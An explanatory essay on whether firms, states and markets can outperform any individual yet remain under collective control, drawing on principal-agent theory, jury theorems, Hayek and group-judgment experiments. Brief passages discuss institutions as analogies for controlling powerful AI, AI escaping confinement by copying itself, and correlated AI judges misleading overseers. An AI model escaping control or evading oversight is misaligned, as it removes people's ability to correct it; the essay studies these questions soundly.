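# Can firms, markets and states be smarter than any person and stay under collective control?

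## What does it mean for an institution to be smarter than any person and still under control?

Firms, states and markets do work that no single person could plan or even follow. Thousands of people design an airliner, for example. Some know how a wing bends under load, others how a turbine blade cracks or how a tired pilot misreads an instrument, and nobody knows all of it. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on advanced AI, says that Boeing can probably design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could.

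That point is about ability, and it leaves open who decides what Boeing builds, who can make the company fix a faulty aircraft, and who can halt production. Shareholders, directors, airlines, regulators and courts each hold some of that power, and hardly any of the people in those positions could design an airliner either. The case therefore raises two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether an institution can solve problems that no individual can. The other is whether the people it exists to serve can still direct it when they could not do its work and cannot check most of it. Scholars have mostly studied these questions separately, the first in research on group judgment and on how prices carry information, and the second in work on corporate governance, regulation and democratic theory.

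### Ability, measured by results

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group or institution to solve problems, measured by its results and not by the ability of its members. This definition avoids the question of whether Boeing has a mind. It also fits ordinary usage better than it may seem to. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, doubts that anyone has a precise definition of intelligence, but observes in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022) that people apply the word to things that take in information, process it in a way observers cannot quite see, and produce decisions of higher value. A stock exchange or a tax office fits this description about as well as a brain does.

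The definition needs two restrictions. First, the task has to be mental, since a crowd can also be stronger than any person. In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) separates the collective body from the collective mind. The slaves who hauled stone for the pyramids combined their strength and had no say in anything, while mathematicians who pool their insights on a hard problem combine only their thinking. Second, the comparison has to be with the best individual, not the average member. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* includes the examples of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one, and a hospital, which treats more kinds of illness than anyone on its staff could. The hospital is closer to what people mean by "smarter than any person", because the therapists only do more of the same work.

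In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms that greater-than-human intelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans do things that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance across many general fields vastly exceeds that of any existing thinking system. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains that adding members or organising them better can improve a collective, and that a collective does best on tasks that people can split into parts and work on in parallel.

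Institutions could have only the collective form of superintelligence, and so far they have a weaker version of it. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, notes that Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than present human groups. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but it can't write an operating system in one minute, however many programmers it hires. AISafety.info also argues, using a thought experiment, that ten thousand average physicists would have been unlikely to invent general relativity. One commenter on the article is less sure of this limit and sees no reason why ordinary minds, organised cleverly enough, could not add up to a deeper one. The commenter admits that it is unclear how far organisation can be pushed.

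*Superintelligence 5* goes further and questions whether collective intelligence is a separate kind of intelligence at all. It may just be one way of getting work done faster or better. If so, a single very fast mind could do anything a group could. The guide also points out that if somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee reacts only as fast as one person can. Whatever extra intelligence Target has went into the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, months or years before. This slowness is a weakness, but it makes the company easier to control, because an owner or a court has time to read procedures that take months to write.

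### Three tests of control

An institution is under collective control if the people it answers to can act together to do three things: set and change its aims, reverse what it has done or at least make it put things right, and shut it down.

An institution can pass these tests to a greater or lesser degree. The power to stop it gives people little control if using that power would do them too much harm. A government could close its country's food markets by decree tomorrow, but the cities would go hungry within days. Runciman stresses how far people have come to rely on the large institutions they built.

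None of the tests requires the people in control to be able to do the institution's work. How much they need to understand depends on their role. Danzig sorts the people who deal with markets, bureaucracies and machines into subjects, whom the system assesses; users, who use it for their own ends; partners, who combine its output with their own judgment; and overseers, who must make sure it works properly. A user such as a driver can rely on an automatic gearbox all her life without knowing what happens inside it. Overseers need to understand more, and they are the ones for whom an institution's superior ability becomes a problem.

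In *Democratic control* (2013), a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit sets two conditions for citizens to control their state. Their influence must steer the state in a direction they accept, and it must be "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious". Roughly, this means that each citizen has a share in the influence, that it does not depend on the goodwill of officials or anybody else, and that it makes a real difference to what the government does. The preceding chapter adds that the shares must be equal.

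Control requires direction as well as influence. Passengers who rush from one side of a ferry to the other influence its course but don't steer it, and voters can influence government in the same way. Pettit (2024), in *Democracy*, rejects the standard definition in political science, on which democracy is a system where competitive elections select the rulers. Under that definition, voters could throw out one government after another and get the same policies each time. He also objects to the populist view of an election as the voice of a single popular will, which he finds obscure, and dangerous because it could lead the majority to tyrannise everyone else. His own standard is a direction acceptable to individuals who are willing to live on equal terms with others.

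Taken literally, this standard means that the people are not in control if even one fair-minded citizen cannot accept the direction of policy. It is hard to think of a state that would pass, so the standard works better as a scale. It also needs adjusting outside politics, because shareholders normally vote in proportion to their shares and nobody expects them to have equal influence. The demand that influence be unconditioned carries over much more easily, since a board that can dismiss a chief executive only with his consent does not control him.

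### No single controller, and no controller

Large institutions rarely have one person in charge of everything, so they can seem to run themselves. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argues that few large corporations are under any particular individual's control, and that even a founder keeps the job only while others see his or her actions as consistent with the company's goals. Apple fired Steve Jobs in 1985, which Kuipers reasons could not have happened if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent.

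Kuipers's argument establishes that Apple was distinct from its most powerful member, but not that Apple was out of control. If anything, the case suggests the opposite, since a company that can remove its founder has people in it who can act together against the strongest individual. Kuipers allows that one could describe the episode as a political process among Apple's senior managers. That leaves the question of whether those managers were acting for Apple's owners or for themselves.

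A similar confusion arises over states. Pettit defends "polycentric" constitutions, which divide power among a legislature, an executive and courts, against the charge that they undermine democratic control. Critics complain that when no office can decide everything, the people have nobody to instruct. One reason to agree with Pettit is that citizens will find it hard to check a ruler if no other body can.

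In a financial panic, by contrast, every investor sells because the others are selling. No investor or group of investors controls the panic, and there is no meeting at which they could call it off. "Nobody controls it" properly describes a case like this, not one in which the wrong people have control, such as a company whose executives in effect choose the directors who are supposed to supervise them.

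### Principals, agents and agency loss

Economists describe this last kind of trouble in terms of principals and agents. The principal is the person or group on whose behalf somebody does a task. The agent is the person, body or system that does the task and has some discretion over how. Delegation means leaving a decision to an agent, with or without limits on what the agent may choose. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting an agent to serve the principal when the two want different things and the agent knows more. Agency loss is the gap between what the principal would get from a perfectly loyal agent and what the principal actually gets.

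Suppose a family runs a shop and makes 20,000 a year from it. A manager who knew the trade and cared only about the family's income would make them 100,000. The manager they hire knows the trade equally well, but she likes short hours and agreeable suppliers, and after her salary the family gets 80,000. The agency loss is the 20,000 difference. The family is still 60,000 better off than when it ran the shop itself, so a principal who refused to accept any agency loss would often have to give up the agent's knowledge too. The family cannot calculate this loss, because it does not know enough about the trade to say what a loyal manager would have earned.

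The terms "principal" and "agent" fit a firm well. Shareholders are the principal, and they elect a board, which appoints the managers. The board is an agent of the shareholders and a principal to the managers, and control can fail at either link. The terms fit a democratic state less well, with citizens as the principal and public officeholders as their agents. Citizens disagree about what they want far more than shareholders do, they cannot leave as easily as shareholders can sell their shares, and their agents have the power to tax and imprison them.

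A market has no principal. Buyers and sellers each have purposes, and may hire agents to pursue them, but nobody gives the market the task of setting the price of bread. Danzig quotes a description of markets as "mindless and purposeless", and notes that the same mechanism prices wages, wheat and Rembrandts alike. The concept of agency loss doesn't apply to a market, because there is no principal whose purposes it could fail to serve. People can still apply the three tests to it, but only from outside, by asking whether a government can change the rules so that trade produces different outcomes, compensate those whom trade has harmed, or suspend trading. Control over markets therefore depends largely on the state, and is unlikely to be much better than citizens' control over the state itself.

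### Where the main writers disagree

Danzig thinks of markets and bureaucracies fairly literally as artificial intelligences. People invented them to handle more information than one mind can, by reducing the world to narrow inputs such as prices and entries on forms. Early complaints that they were alien and inhuman mostly faded. Complaints persisted about the values built into both systems and the externalities they ignored (costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and so are missing from its price). Enthusiasts had presented the systems as neutral ways of allocating things until failures exposed these problems. Governments then stepped in. Bureaucracies came to regulate markets, while courts, investigators and higher layers of management came to regulate bureaucracies.

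Danzig gives an uncomfortable account of societies learning to govern what they had made. Remedies lag behind the problems they address, the controls took centuries to develop, and regulation provokes backlashes that lead to further rules about the regulators. He also chose his examples for what they show about machines and does not claim that they are representative. His history is therefore decent evidence that people keep building controls, but rather thin evidence about how well they work.

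Kuipers is more worried. He counts corporations as intelligent agents, in the sense that AI textbooks use, because they have goals, make plans and act on them. The corporations that survive competition are good at accumulating and protecting wealth, and they spend some of it on influencing voters and legislators. Human law creates corporations, so people could in principle change the terms, but Kuipers asks whether they still have the power to do so. He fears that people could be subjugated like chickens and dairy cows, which are in no danger of extinction, though he does not think this is inevitable. His worry matters for Pettit's condition that influence be unconditioned, because the right to change corporate law gives people less control if corporations help to decide how they vote on it.

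Runciman, whose subtitle is *How We Gave Control of our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs*, accepts that states and companies are artificial agents. They have made people richer and longer-lived, and are so powerful that nobody can be sure of keeping them under control. But he does not think the state is clever. He follows Thomas Hobbes, who in *Leviathan* (1651) called the state an "artificial man", stronger than the natural kind. Hobbes thought that groups tended to be stupider than their members, and wanted a state that would keep running even with a fool in charge. Runciman says the state has "superagency", meaning that it acts on a scale no person can match, with judgment that is recognisably human. If he is right, the question of how to control states is more about their reach than about superior intelligence. But this does not explain the airliner, and Runciman grants that groups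 can have kinds of knowledge that individuals lack.

Some people deny that institutions are superhuman in any sense that matters because, according to Arbital, an outsider can often see a better strategy than the one a corporation is following. This objection also matters for control. If outsiders can spot a company's mistakes, its overseers can act on them, and success in controlling companies would then tell us little about controlling an agent whose mistakes nobody could spot.

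### Does control mean holding the group back?

AI Impacts, a project that researches the long-term prospects of AI, treats institutions as past attempts to create and control something that outperforms individuals. In a research agenda that is partly about machines, it asks whether any human organisation has the features that some researchers expect to produce runaway self-improvement and catastrophe, and, if none has, what makes organisations different. It also asks how closely controlling an institution resembles giving a powerful AI the right values, and how much the differences between people and software weaken the comparison. For example, a fence can confine people but is much less reliable against a program that can be copied. Another question is whether, on some tasks, there is a limit to how much better a large organisation can be than one person.

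For firms and states in their own right, the most important question is whether control requires "limiting the cognitive performance of groups", or whether some control mechanisms keep working as the group becomes more intelligent. Both kinds of control are conceivable. A law that caps the size of banks controls them by restricting what they can do. An audit need not restrict anything, and if a company hires better accountants, its auditor can do the same. The division of powers is a disputed case. Critics say that it creates too many points at which somebody can veto a decision, and so leads to gridlock. Pettit argues against this view, but if the critics are right, the division of powers gives citizens control while making their government less able to solve problems.

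In the discussion beneath the agenda, someone replying to a sceptic suggests that useful evidence could come from historical cases in which people set limits on an institution before it became so much smarter than them that they could no longer improve on its decisions. Such cases may exist even if today's corporations make plenty of visible mistakes. People who write a constitution attempt something like this, and so does a legislature that charters a company.

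## How do groups and markets work out what no member knows?

Whether people can limit an institution in advance depends partly on where its ability comes from. Members of large institutions pool judgments, divide up the work, catch each other's mistakes and trade at prices, so controlling the institution is seldom a matter of controlling one brilliant person. Each of these methods works only under certain conditions. People who want to steer an institution need to know those conditions, because a reform that gives overseers more control can also destroy what made the institution capable.

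### Pooling judgments

The simplest way to pool judgments is to vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved what scholars now call the jury theorem, which concerns a group choosing between two answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every member has the same chance of being right and that this chance is above 50%. It also assumes that members' errors are independent, so learning that one member is wrong gives no reason to expect the others to be. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

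If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three voters is right 65% of the time, a majority of eleven 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. In the largest group, about 61 voters will be right on average, and the majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer happen to be right. The theorem also implies that if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 will be wrong about 98% of the time.

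Real voters are rarely independent, and a secret ballot does not make them so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). Jurors who never talk to each other have still heard the same witnesses and perhaps sat in the same hot courtroom. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so the others are more likely to have got it wrong too.

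Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for this. Larger groups are still more reliable, but they can't become more reliable than the evidence they share. Suppose the evidence points the right way in nine cases out of ten, and in those cases each voter has a 62.5% chance of being right. In the tenth case the evidence is misleading, and the chance drops to 37.5%. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but a majority vote of 101 of them is right only about 90% of the time, and a million voters would do hardly any better.

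Extra voters can even make a group less accurate if they know less than the existing ones. Three experts who are each right 80% of the time reach the right answer by majority in about 90% of cases. Adding two novices who are right 55% of the time lowers the figure to about 85%. Giving a vote to everybody an institution answers to could therefore make its decisions worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes the reply that nobody can be sure who the novices are. A university degree, for example, may be a poor guide to who judges well.

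If the question is "how much?", a group can average its members' estimates. Take n people whose guesses are neither too high nor too low on average. Each person's error has variance σ² (its average squared size), and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. To get the variance of the group's average, add up n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divide by n². The result simplifies to:

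σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As the crowd grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same. The average of n independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/n, so the average of n correlated estimates has the same variance as the average of 1/[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n] independent ones. The table gives this number for crowds of different sizes.

| People in the crowd | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
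|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.2, no crowd of any size beats five independent judges of the same quality. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proves this limit, but the basic point is much older. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly when the sources depend on one another.

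The ceiling applies to averages, and a majority vote can sometimes exceed it, depending on the pattern of the correlation as well as its size. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a case in which all members occasionally copy a single opinion and otherwise judge independently. If they copy one time in five, any two votes have a correlation of 0.2. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 60% of the time when they copy and 98% of the time when they don't, or about 90% overall. Five independent voters would be right only 68% of the time.

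Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors affect a panel of nine AI language models from 2024 and 2025. The models classified pairs of sentences that 100 people had already classified. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, so an overseer shouldn't treat a unanimous panel as close to proof. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Human annotators scored higher on Kohli's measure of independence, between 4.0 and 5.8.

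Averaging also doesn't remove bias, an error that most people make in the same direction. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) cites three experiments in which people guessed the number of sweets in a jar, the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. The crowd's average was off by 16.5% for the sweets, 1.8% for the strip and 28.4% for the pages, while the best individual guesses were off by 0.9%, 0.4% and 2%. The comparison favours the individuals, since nobody could have known beforehand whose guess would be best. But if the crowd was reasonably big, an error of 28% is too large to be due to chance.

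The social scientist Scott Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, presents an identity that many people cite as the reason crowds are wise: crowd error equals average error minus diversity. Crowd error is the squared error of the group's average guess. Average error is the average of the members' squared errors. Diversity is the average squared distance between the members' guesses and the group's average. If the truth is 100 and two people guess 90 and 120, their average is 105 and the crowd error is 25. The average error is 250 and the diversity is 225, which also gives 25. Page applies the identity to a famous contest in which visitors to a country fair guessed the weight of an ox. The average error was 2,956.0 and the diversity was 2,955.4, so the crowd error was 0.6. A typical visitor was wrong by about 54 pounds and the crowd by less than one.

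The identity is true of any set of guesses, so it can't explain why some crowds do well. It guarantees that a crowd's error is never larger than its members' average error, but more diversity won't necessarily help, because changing the guesses generally changes the average error too. If the second person guesses 150 instead of 120, diversity rises from 225 to 900 and the crowd's error rises from 25 to 400. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) contains a similar example and criticises Page for saying in a lecture that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its members think alike, though it acknowledges that he has made the point correctly elsewhere.

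In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) found that the crowd in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional forecasters had only a moderate advantage over its members. The crowd's error was larger when the forecasts were more diverse, probably because forecasters disagree most when the economy is hardest to predict. Pooling works better when people can build the diversity deliberately and check the results. In a contest to predict how Netflix customers would rate films, one team's best single model improved on the company's own predictions by 6.8%, and a combination of its 107 models improved on them by 8.4%.

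### Dividing the work

Voters and forecasters all answer the same question, but the people who design an airliner answer thousands of different ones, so averaging could not do their work. Each contributes specialised knowledge, and the parts they design have to fit together. Specialisation reduces the learning required as well as the labour. As AI Impacts notes, teaching somebody a task often takes less effort than letting them work it out, so what one engineer discovers about metal fatigue can soon be available to all her colleagues.

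This requires coordination, which takes time. Ten people can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so if everyone in a large group consulted everyone else, they would have little time for anything else. Organisations therefore need a way to decide who must talk to whom.

Ronald Coase, in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), asked why companies exist when people could coordinate by buying and selling. An engineer, for example, could sell each day's drawings to the highest bidder. Coase answered that using a market has costs, because somebody has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. Employment replaces many of these contracts with one, under which the worker agrees, within limits, to follow the employer's directions. A worker then moves from one department to another because a manager tells him to, regardless of prices.

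Directing people also has costs. Without them, one giant company could run everything. As a firm grows, its managers make more mistakes about where to put people and materials. In Coase's account, the firm stops growing when organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as carrying it out on the market. The firm's boundary matters for control because someone inside it can give orders, so a shareholder or regulator who wants the company to behave differently at least knows whom to talk to.

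An organisation needs more than authority to find the person who knows the answer. In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), the economist Luis Garicano describes workers who run into problems, some common and some rare. Teaching everybody to solve every problem would be wasteful, so the workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to a specialist, who passes the hardest further up. Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can solve nine out of ten, and the specialist needs a fifth of a day for each question. Fifty workers then send her five questions a day, the most she can handle. If the workers could solve only eight out of ten, she could support just 25 of them. When communication takes less time, it makes sense to train the workers less and rely on specialists more.

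In this kind of hierarchy, the people at the top know how to solve unusual problems, but they might not know how to solve the usual ones that the people below them handle. The arrangement works as long as workers recognise the problems they can't solve and are willing to pass them on. A mechanic who mistakes a crack for a scratch won't report it, and nor will one who expects to be blamed for it. Senior managers save time by hearing only about exceptions, but they can't easily learn about the exceptions that nobody reports.

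### Correcting errors and sharing memory

Groups can also improve on their members' ideas by checking them. In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave reasoning puzzles to individuals and to groups of four. When a puzzle could be solved by anyone, the groups succeeded much more often than the individuals did. AI Impacts notes that on two puzzles nobody solved, most of the suggestions the groups rejected were wrong, and most rejections came from someone other than the proposer.

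The groups succeed partly because a group is more likely than one person to include someone who can solve the puzzle alone. If one person in five can solve it, a random group of four will contain at least one solver 59% of the time, and the others only have to recognise the right answer when they hear it. Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon raised this possibility in the 1950s. Such a group is more reliable than its typical member, but it hasn't worked out anything that no member knew.

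Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated groups in which one problem solver looks for improvements until it gets stuck, then another takes over, and the group stops when none of them can find anything better. According to Page's slides, 20 solvers picked at random almost always beat the 20 best. The best solvers tend to search in similar ways, so they get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to this effect, but *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* argues that its assumptions nearly contain its conclusion. Hong and Page assume that the best solver sometimes fails. The group of the best turns out to be copies of that one solver, so it does no better than she does alone. The random group is large enough that it almost certainly includes whoever is needed to improve on her, and its members never disagree. Under different assumptions, which allow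 disagreement and let one member of the diverse group make a single kind of mistake, the less diverse group does better. This criticism seems right about the theorem. It doesn't refute the modest idea that a person who is stuck needs a colleague who would have got stuck somewhere else, but it does mean that the theorem gives no general reason to choose variety over skill.

A group can use what a member knows only if it comes up in discussion. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best when judged on all the information. When every member had read everything, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided this candidate's good points among the members but showed everyone the good points of a rival. The members still had all the facts between them,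 but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate. Psychologists call this set-up a hidden profile.

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) cites a review of 65 studies in which groups discussed shared facts much more than facts that only one member held. These groups were also far less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the information. This is partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four members of a group will come up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also tend to form a preference before the meeting, which affects how they judge what they hear.

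One remedy is for members to know who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory. A nurse doesn't have to remember how two drugs interact if she remembers which pharmacist to ask. The group loses some of this shared memory when the pharmacist leaves, so large organisations rely heavily on written records.

Han used AI models to test how much such arrangements help, because a researcher can change how models are arranged without changing their ability. The task was a puzzle with twelve possible answers and sixteen clue cards, and no worker saw enough cards to solve it alone. A procedure collected the workers' clues, checked them against the cards and put them in one table. With this procedure, a small model scored 58 percentage points higher than a model almost nine times its size that had no such table. Accuracy was 26% when three workers held two cards each and 100% when four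 workers covered the whole pack. Han designed the puzzle so that no amount of reasoning could supply a missing clue, and the advantage would shrink on tasks where a better reasoner could manage without the table. But boards and parliaments do face problems that reasoning can't solve without the missing information. Twelve directors may together know all the facts needed to reject a project and still approve it, and cleverer directors would not necessarily do better.

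### Prices

Prices let people use each other's knowledge without meeting. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody ever has all the data about a society's economic problem, so economists were wrong to treat it as a calculation somebody could carry out with that data. Much of the knowledge that matters concerns a particular time and place. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, and statistics lose it because they must lump together things that differ in location or quality.

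Hayek's example is tin. Perhaps a mine has closed, or somebody has found a profitable new use for the metal. The few people who know about it change what they buy and sell, and the price goes up. A canner who can easily switch to glass will do so, while a solder maker with no good substitute keeps buying tin at the higher price. Demand for glass then rises, and its users start to economise too. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though hardly any of them know, or need to know, whether supply fell or demand rose.

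Each trader contributes knowledge of his or her own circumstances, and the others need to see only the price. Hayek compared traders to an engineer who watches a few dials. He thought they adjusted in the right direction, though not perfectly, and he accepted that the system works less well when prices are rigid. He also claimed that even a single mind with all the data would have to invent something like prices to keep its calculations manageable.

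Hayek deliberately provoked his readers by describing the problem as "how to dispense with the need of conscious control". A regulator who demanded a full explanation for every change in the price of tin would be asking for knowledge that nobody has. Hayek was arguing against central planning, and his argument is much weaker against people who want to change the rules of trade but leave individual decisions to the traders.

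He offered no experiments, but Vernon Smith supplied some in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962). Smith gave each student a card showing either the most they could pay as a buyer or the least they could accept as a seller. The students called out bids and offers, and anyone could accept one. Only Smith knew enough to draw the supply and demand curves, yet within a few rounds prices usually settled close to where the curves crossed. His markets had a few dozen traders at most, and each knew only the limit on their own card, whereas economists had tended to assume that this result required a great many well-informed traders.

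Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder (1988) set traders a harder task, in which the price had to reveal a fact. The traders bought and sold a certificate whose payout depended on whether the experimenters had drawn X, Y or Z. If the answer was Z, some traders learned that it was not X and the others that it was not Y. Nobody knew the answer, but together they had enough information to work it out. When the certificate paid every trader the same amount, prices came close to its true value. Prices were also accurate when there was a separate certificate for each possible answer. But when there was only one certificate and it paid different traders different amounts, prices did not reveal the answer. A high bid could mean that the bidder had good news or that the certificate paid her more, and the other traders could not tell which.

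Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993) ran markets in which the traders were computer programs with no intelligence. The programs made bids and offers at random, within a budget limit that stopped them from paying more than an item was worth to them or selling it for less than it cost them. These markets typically captured 97% or more of the possible gains from trade, about as much as markets of people. Without the budget limit, the programs did markedly worse.

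This result comes from the rules. The budget limit prevents anyone from trading at a loss. The auction gives priority to the highest bid, and traders who value an item more can bid higher. A buyer who bids at random up to 100 will outbid one who bids at random up to 60 seven times out of ten. Goods therefore tend to go to those who value them most, even though no trader intends this.

So part of a market's intelligence belongs to its rules, in the sense that changing the rules can make the results much better or worse with the same traders. The traders' abilities can matter too. In the 1990s the computer scientist Dave Cliff showed that random traders' prices settle near the right level only if the supply and demand curves have a convenient shape, and that in other cases the traders need some ability to learn. Random bidding would hardly have solved Plott and Sunder's puzzle either, since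 traders there had to infer something from one another's behaviour.

Rules also affect what information people look for. Hong, Page and Riolo (2012), in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, simulated people who each looked at a few clues and then predicted an outcome by majority vote. In some runs, everyone who was right earned the same fixed reward. In others, those who were right split a pot, so each earned more when fewer people were right. Some runs also let people copy more successful forecasters. The shared pot without copying produced the most accurate majority and the least accurate individuals, because it encouraged people to look at clues that others ignored. An organisation that rewards individual accuracy and encourages everyone to imitate its best forecasters could therefore make its collective predictions less accurate.

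This is fairly good news for collective control, because voters and regulators can change a rule without knowing what the traders know. But they can also do damage without noticing. If Hong and colleagues are right, a reform that makes every forecaster better might make the market worse, and someone who inspected the forecasters one at a time would think the reform had worked.

### When prices mislead

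Sensible people can settle on the wrong choice by copying one another. Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, explained how in 1992. Suppose people choose in turn between two options. Each has private evidence that is right 60% of the time, and can see what earlier people chose but not why. If the first two choose the same option, the third should follow them even if her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same, so their own evidence no longer affects what they choose. If people follow their own evidence whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, the crowd will settle on the wrong option about 31% of the time. If 101 such people instead vote in secret, each on their own evidence, the majority will be wrong about 2% of the time.

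Prices weaken this kind of herding. Each purchase makes a popular investment more expensive, which gives anybody with contrary evidence a reason to sell. Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky (1998) showed that the simple form of herding disappears when the price adjusts fully, though it can return when traders are unsure of both the investment's value and something else, such as how well informed other traders are. Debt can also cause panics. An investor who must repay a loan has to sell regardless of what she thinks the investment is worth, so the falling price may reflect her debts more than the investment's value.

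Prices also mislead when nobody trades the thing that matters. A smelter that fills the next valley with smoke pays for its ore, fuel and labour but not for the illness it causes. This unpaid cost, called an externality, makes tin too cheap, so everyone along Hayek's chain responds sensibly to the wrong price. The people in the valley can't buy clean air, and people not yet born can't take part in any market. When markets are missing, prices can also fail to reflect what traders know, as when Plott and Sunder's traders had one certificate where they needed three. Some companies have set up internal prediction markets to fill gaps of this kind.

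Even where a market exists, it reflects only what people can pay for. Hayek wrote that tin moves to where people need it more urgently, but buyers express urgency in money, so a rich household's ornaments may use tin that a poor household needed for food. A government can tax the smelter's smoke or give the poor household money, but the price of tin won't help it decide how much to tax or give.

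## On which tasks do institutions outperform the best individual?

A thousand engineers can design an airliner together because each can work on a part of it. The benefit of adding people is much less obvious when a thousand chess players on the same side have to choose a single move.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the main author of Arbital, uses this difference to argue that corporations are not superintelligences. According to Arbital, a corporation is far better than any individual at mental work that can be divided among many people. At other mental work, it ranges from worse than an ordinary person to about as good as its best member. Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft that had to play Go in 2010. It could let its strongest player choose the moves, but she would play only a little better than she did alone, and the world champion would beat her. He thinks corporate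 strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, so companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee and often worse than their chief executive.

### Divisible and indivisible work

Suppose n people can divide a share p of a job among themselves but must do the rest one step after another. The team will finish 1/[(1 − p) + p/n] times as fast as one person, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If they can't divide the task, each member can still suggest an answer and the group can pick the best one. Suppose the quality of suggestions follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

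| People | Speed-up if 90% of the job divides | Speed-up if 99% divides | Average quality of the best suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 123 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 | 149 |

Nobody can do a job that would take one person 500 years, but a thousand people could finish it in five and a half years if they could divide 99% of it. The last column rises more slowly, even on the generous assumptions that people think independently and that the group always recognises the best idea. Each idea comes from one person, so the group never gets beyond what some individual could think of.

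Yudkowsky adds that a company thinks no faster than its members and can do little to improve their minds. When it tries to reform how it thinks, it tends to produce more bureaucracy rather than better executives.

Some older experiments on AI Impacts' list fit this way of sorting tasks. Thorndike (1938) found that groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. Solvers can work on different clues, while a person making a crossword has to fit each word to the ones that cross it. Taylor and Faust (1952) had people play a version of twenty questions, in which a good question depends on the previous answer. Groups did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. These results are only suggestive, since beating individuals in general is much easier than beating the best one.

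### Chess against a crowd

Chess is a harder test, because the team has to agree on one move and everybody knows who the best individual is. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, played an internet game against a team called the World, which anyone could join and which chose its moves by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and Yudkowsky cites the game as evidence for his view.

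In *The Kasparov-World Match*, Marko and Haworth (1999), who both played chess for the World team, describe it as more organised than a crowd. About 5,000 people voted, and 90 to 95% of them saw only the moves that four young coaches recommended. Most of the serious analysis came from 10 to 20 regulars on a bulletin board. One of the coaches, 15-year-old Irina Krush, drew on their work and presented it to the voters with detailed arguments. The World surprised Kasparov with a new queen move on move ten, and still had chances of a draw after fifty moves.

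The voting started to go wrong on move 51, when the bulletin board's choice narrowly lost to a move its analysts thought weaker. Some people boasted that they had stuffed the ballot, and one team member showed that he could supply 5% of the vote by himself. On move 58 Krush's recommendation arrived late because of an email failure, and the voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly.

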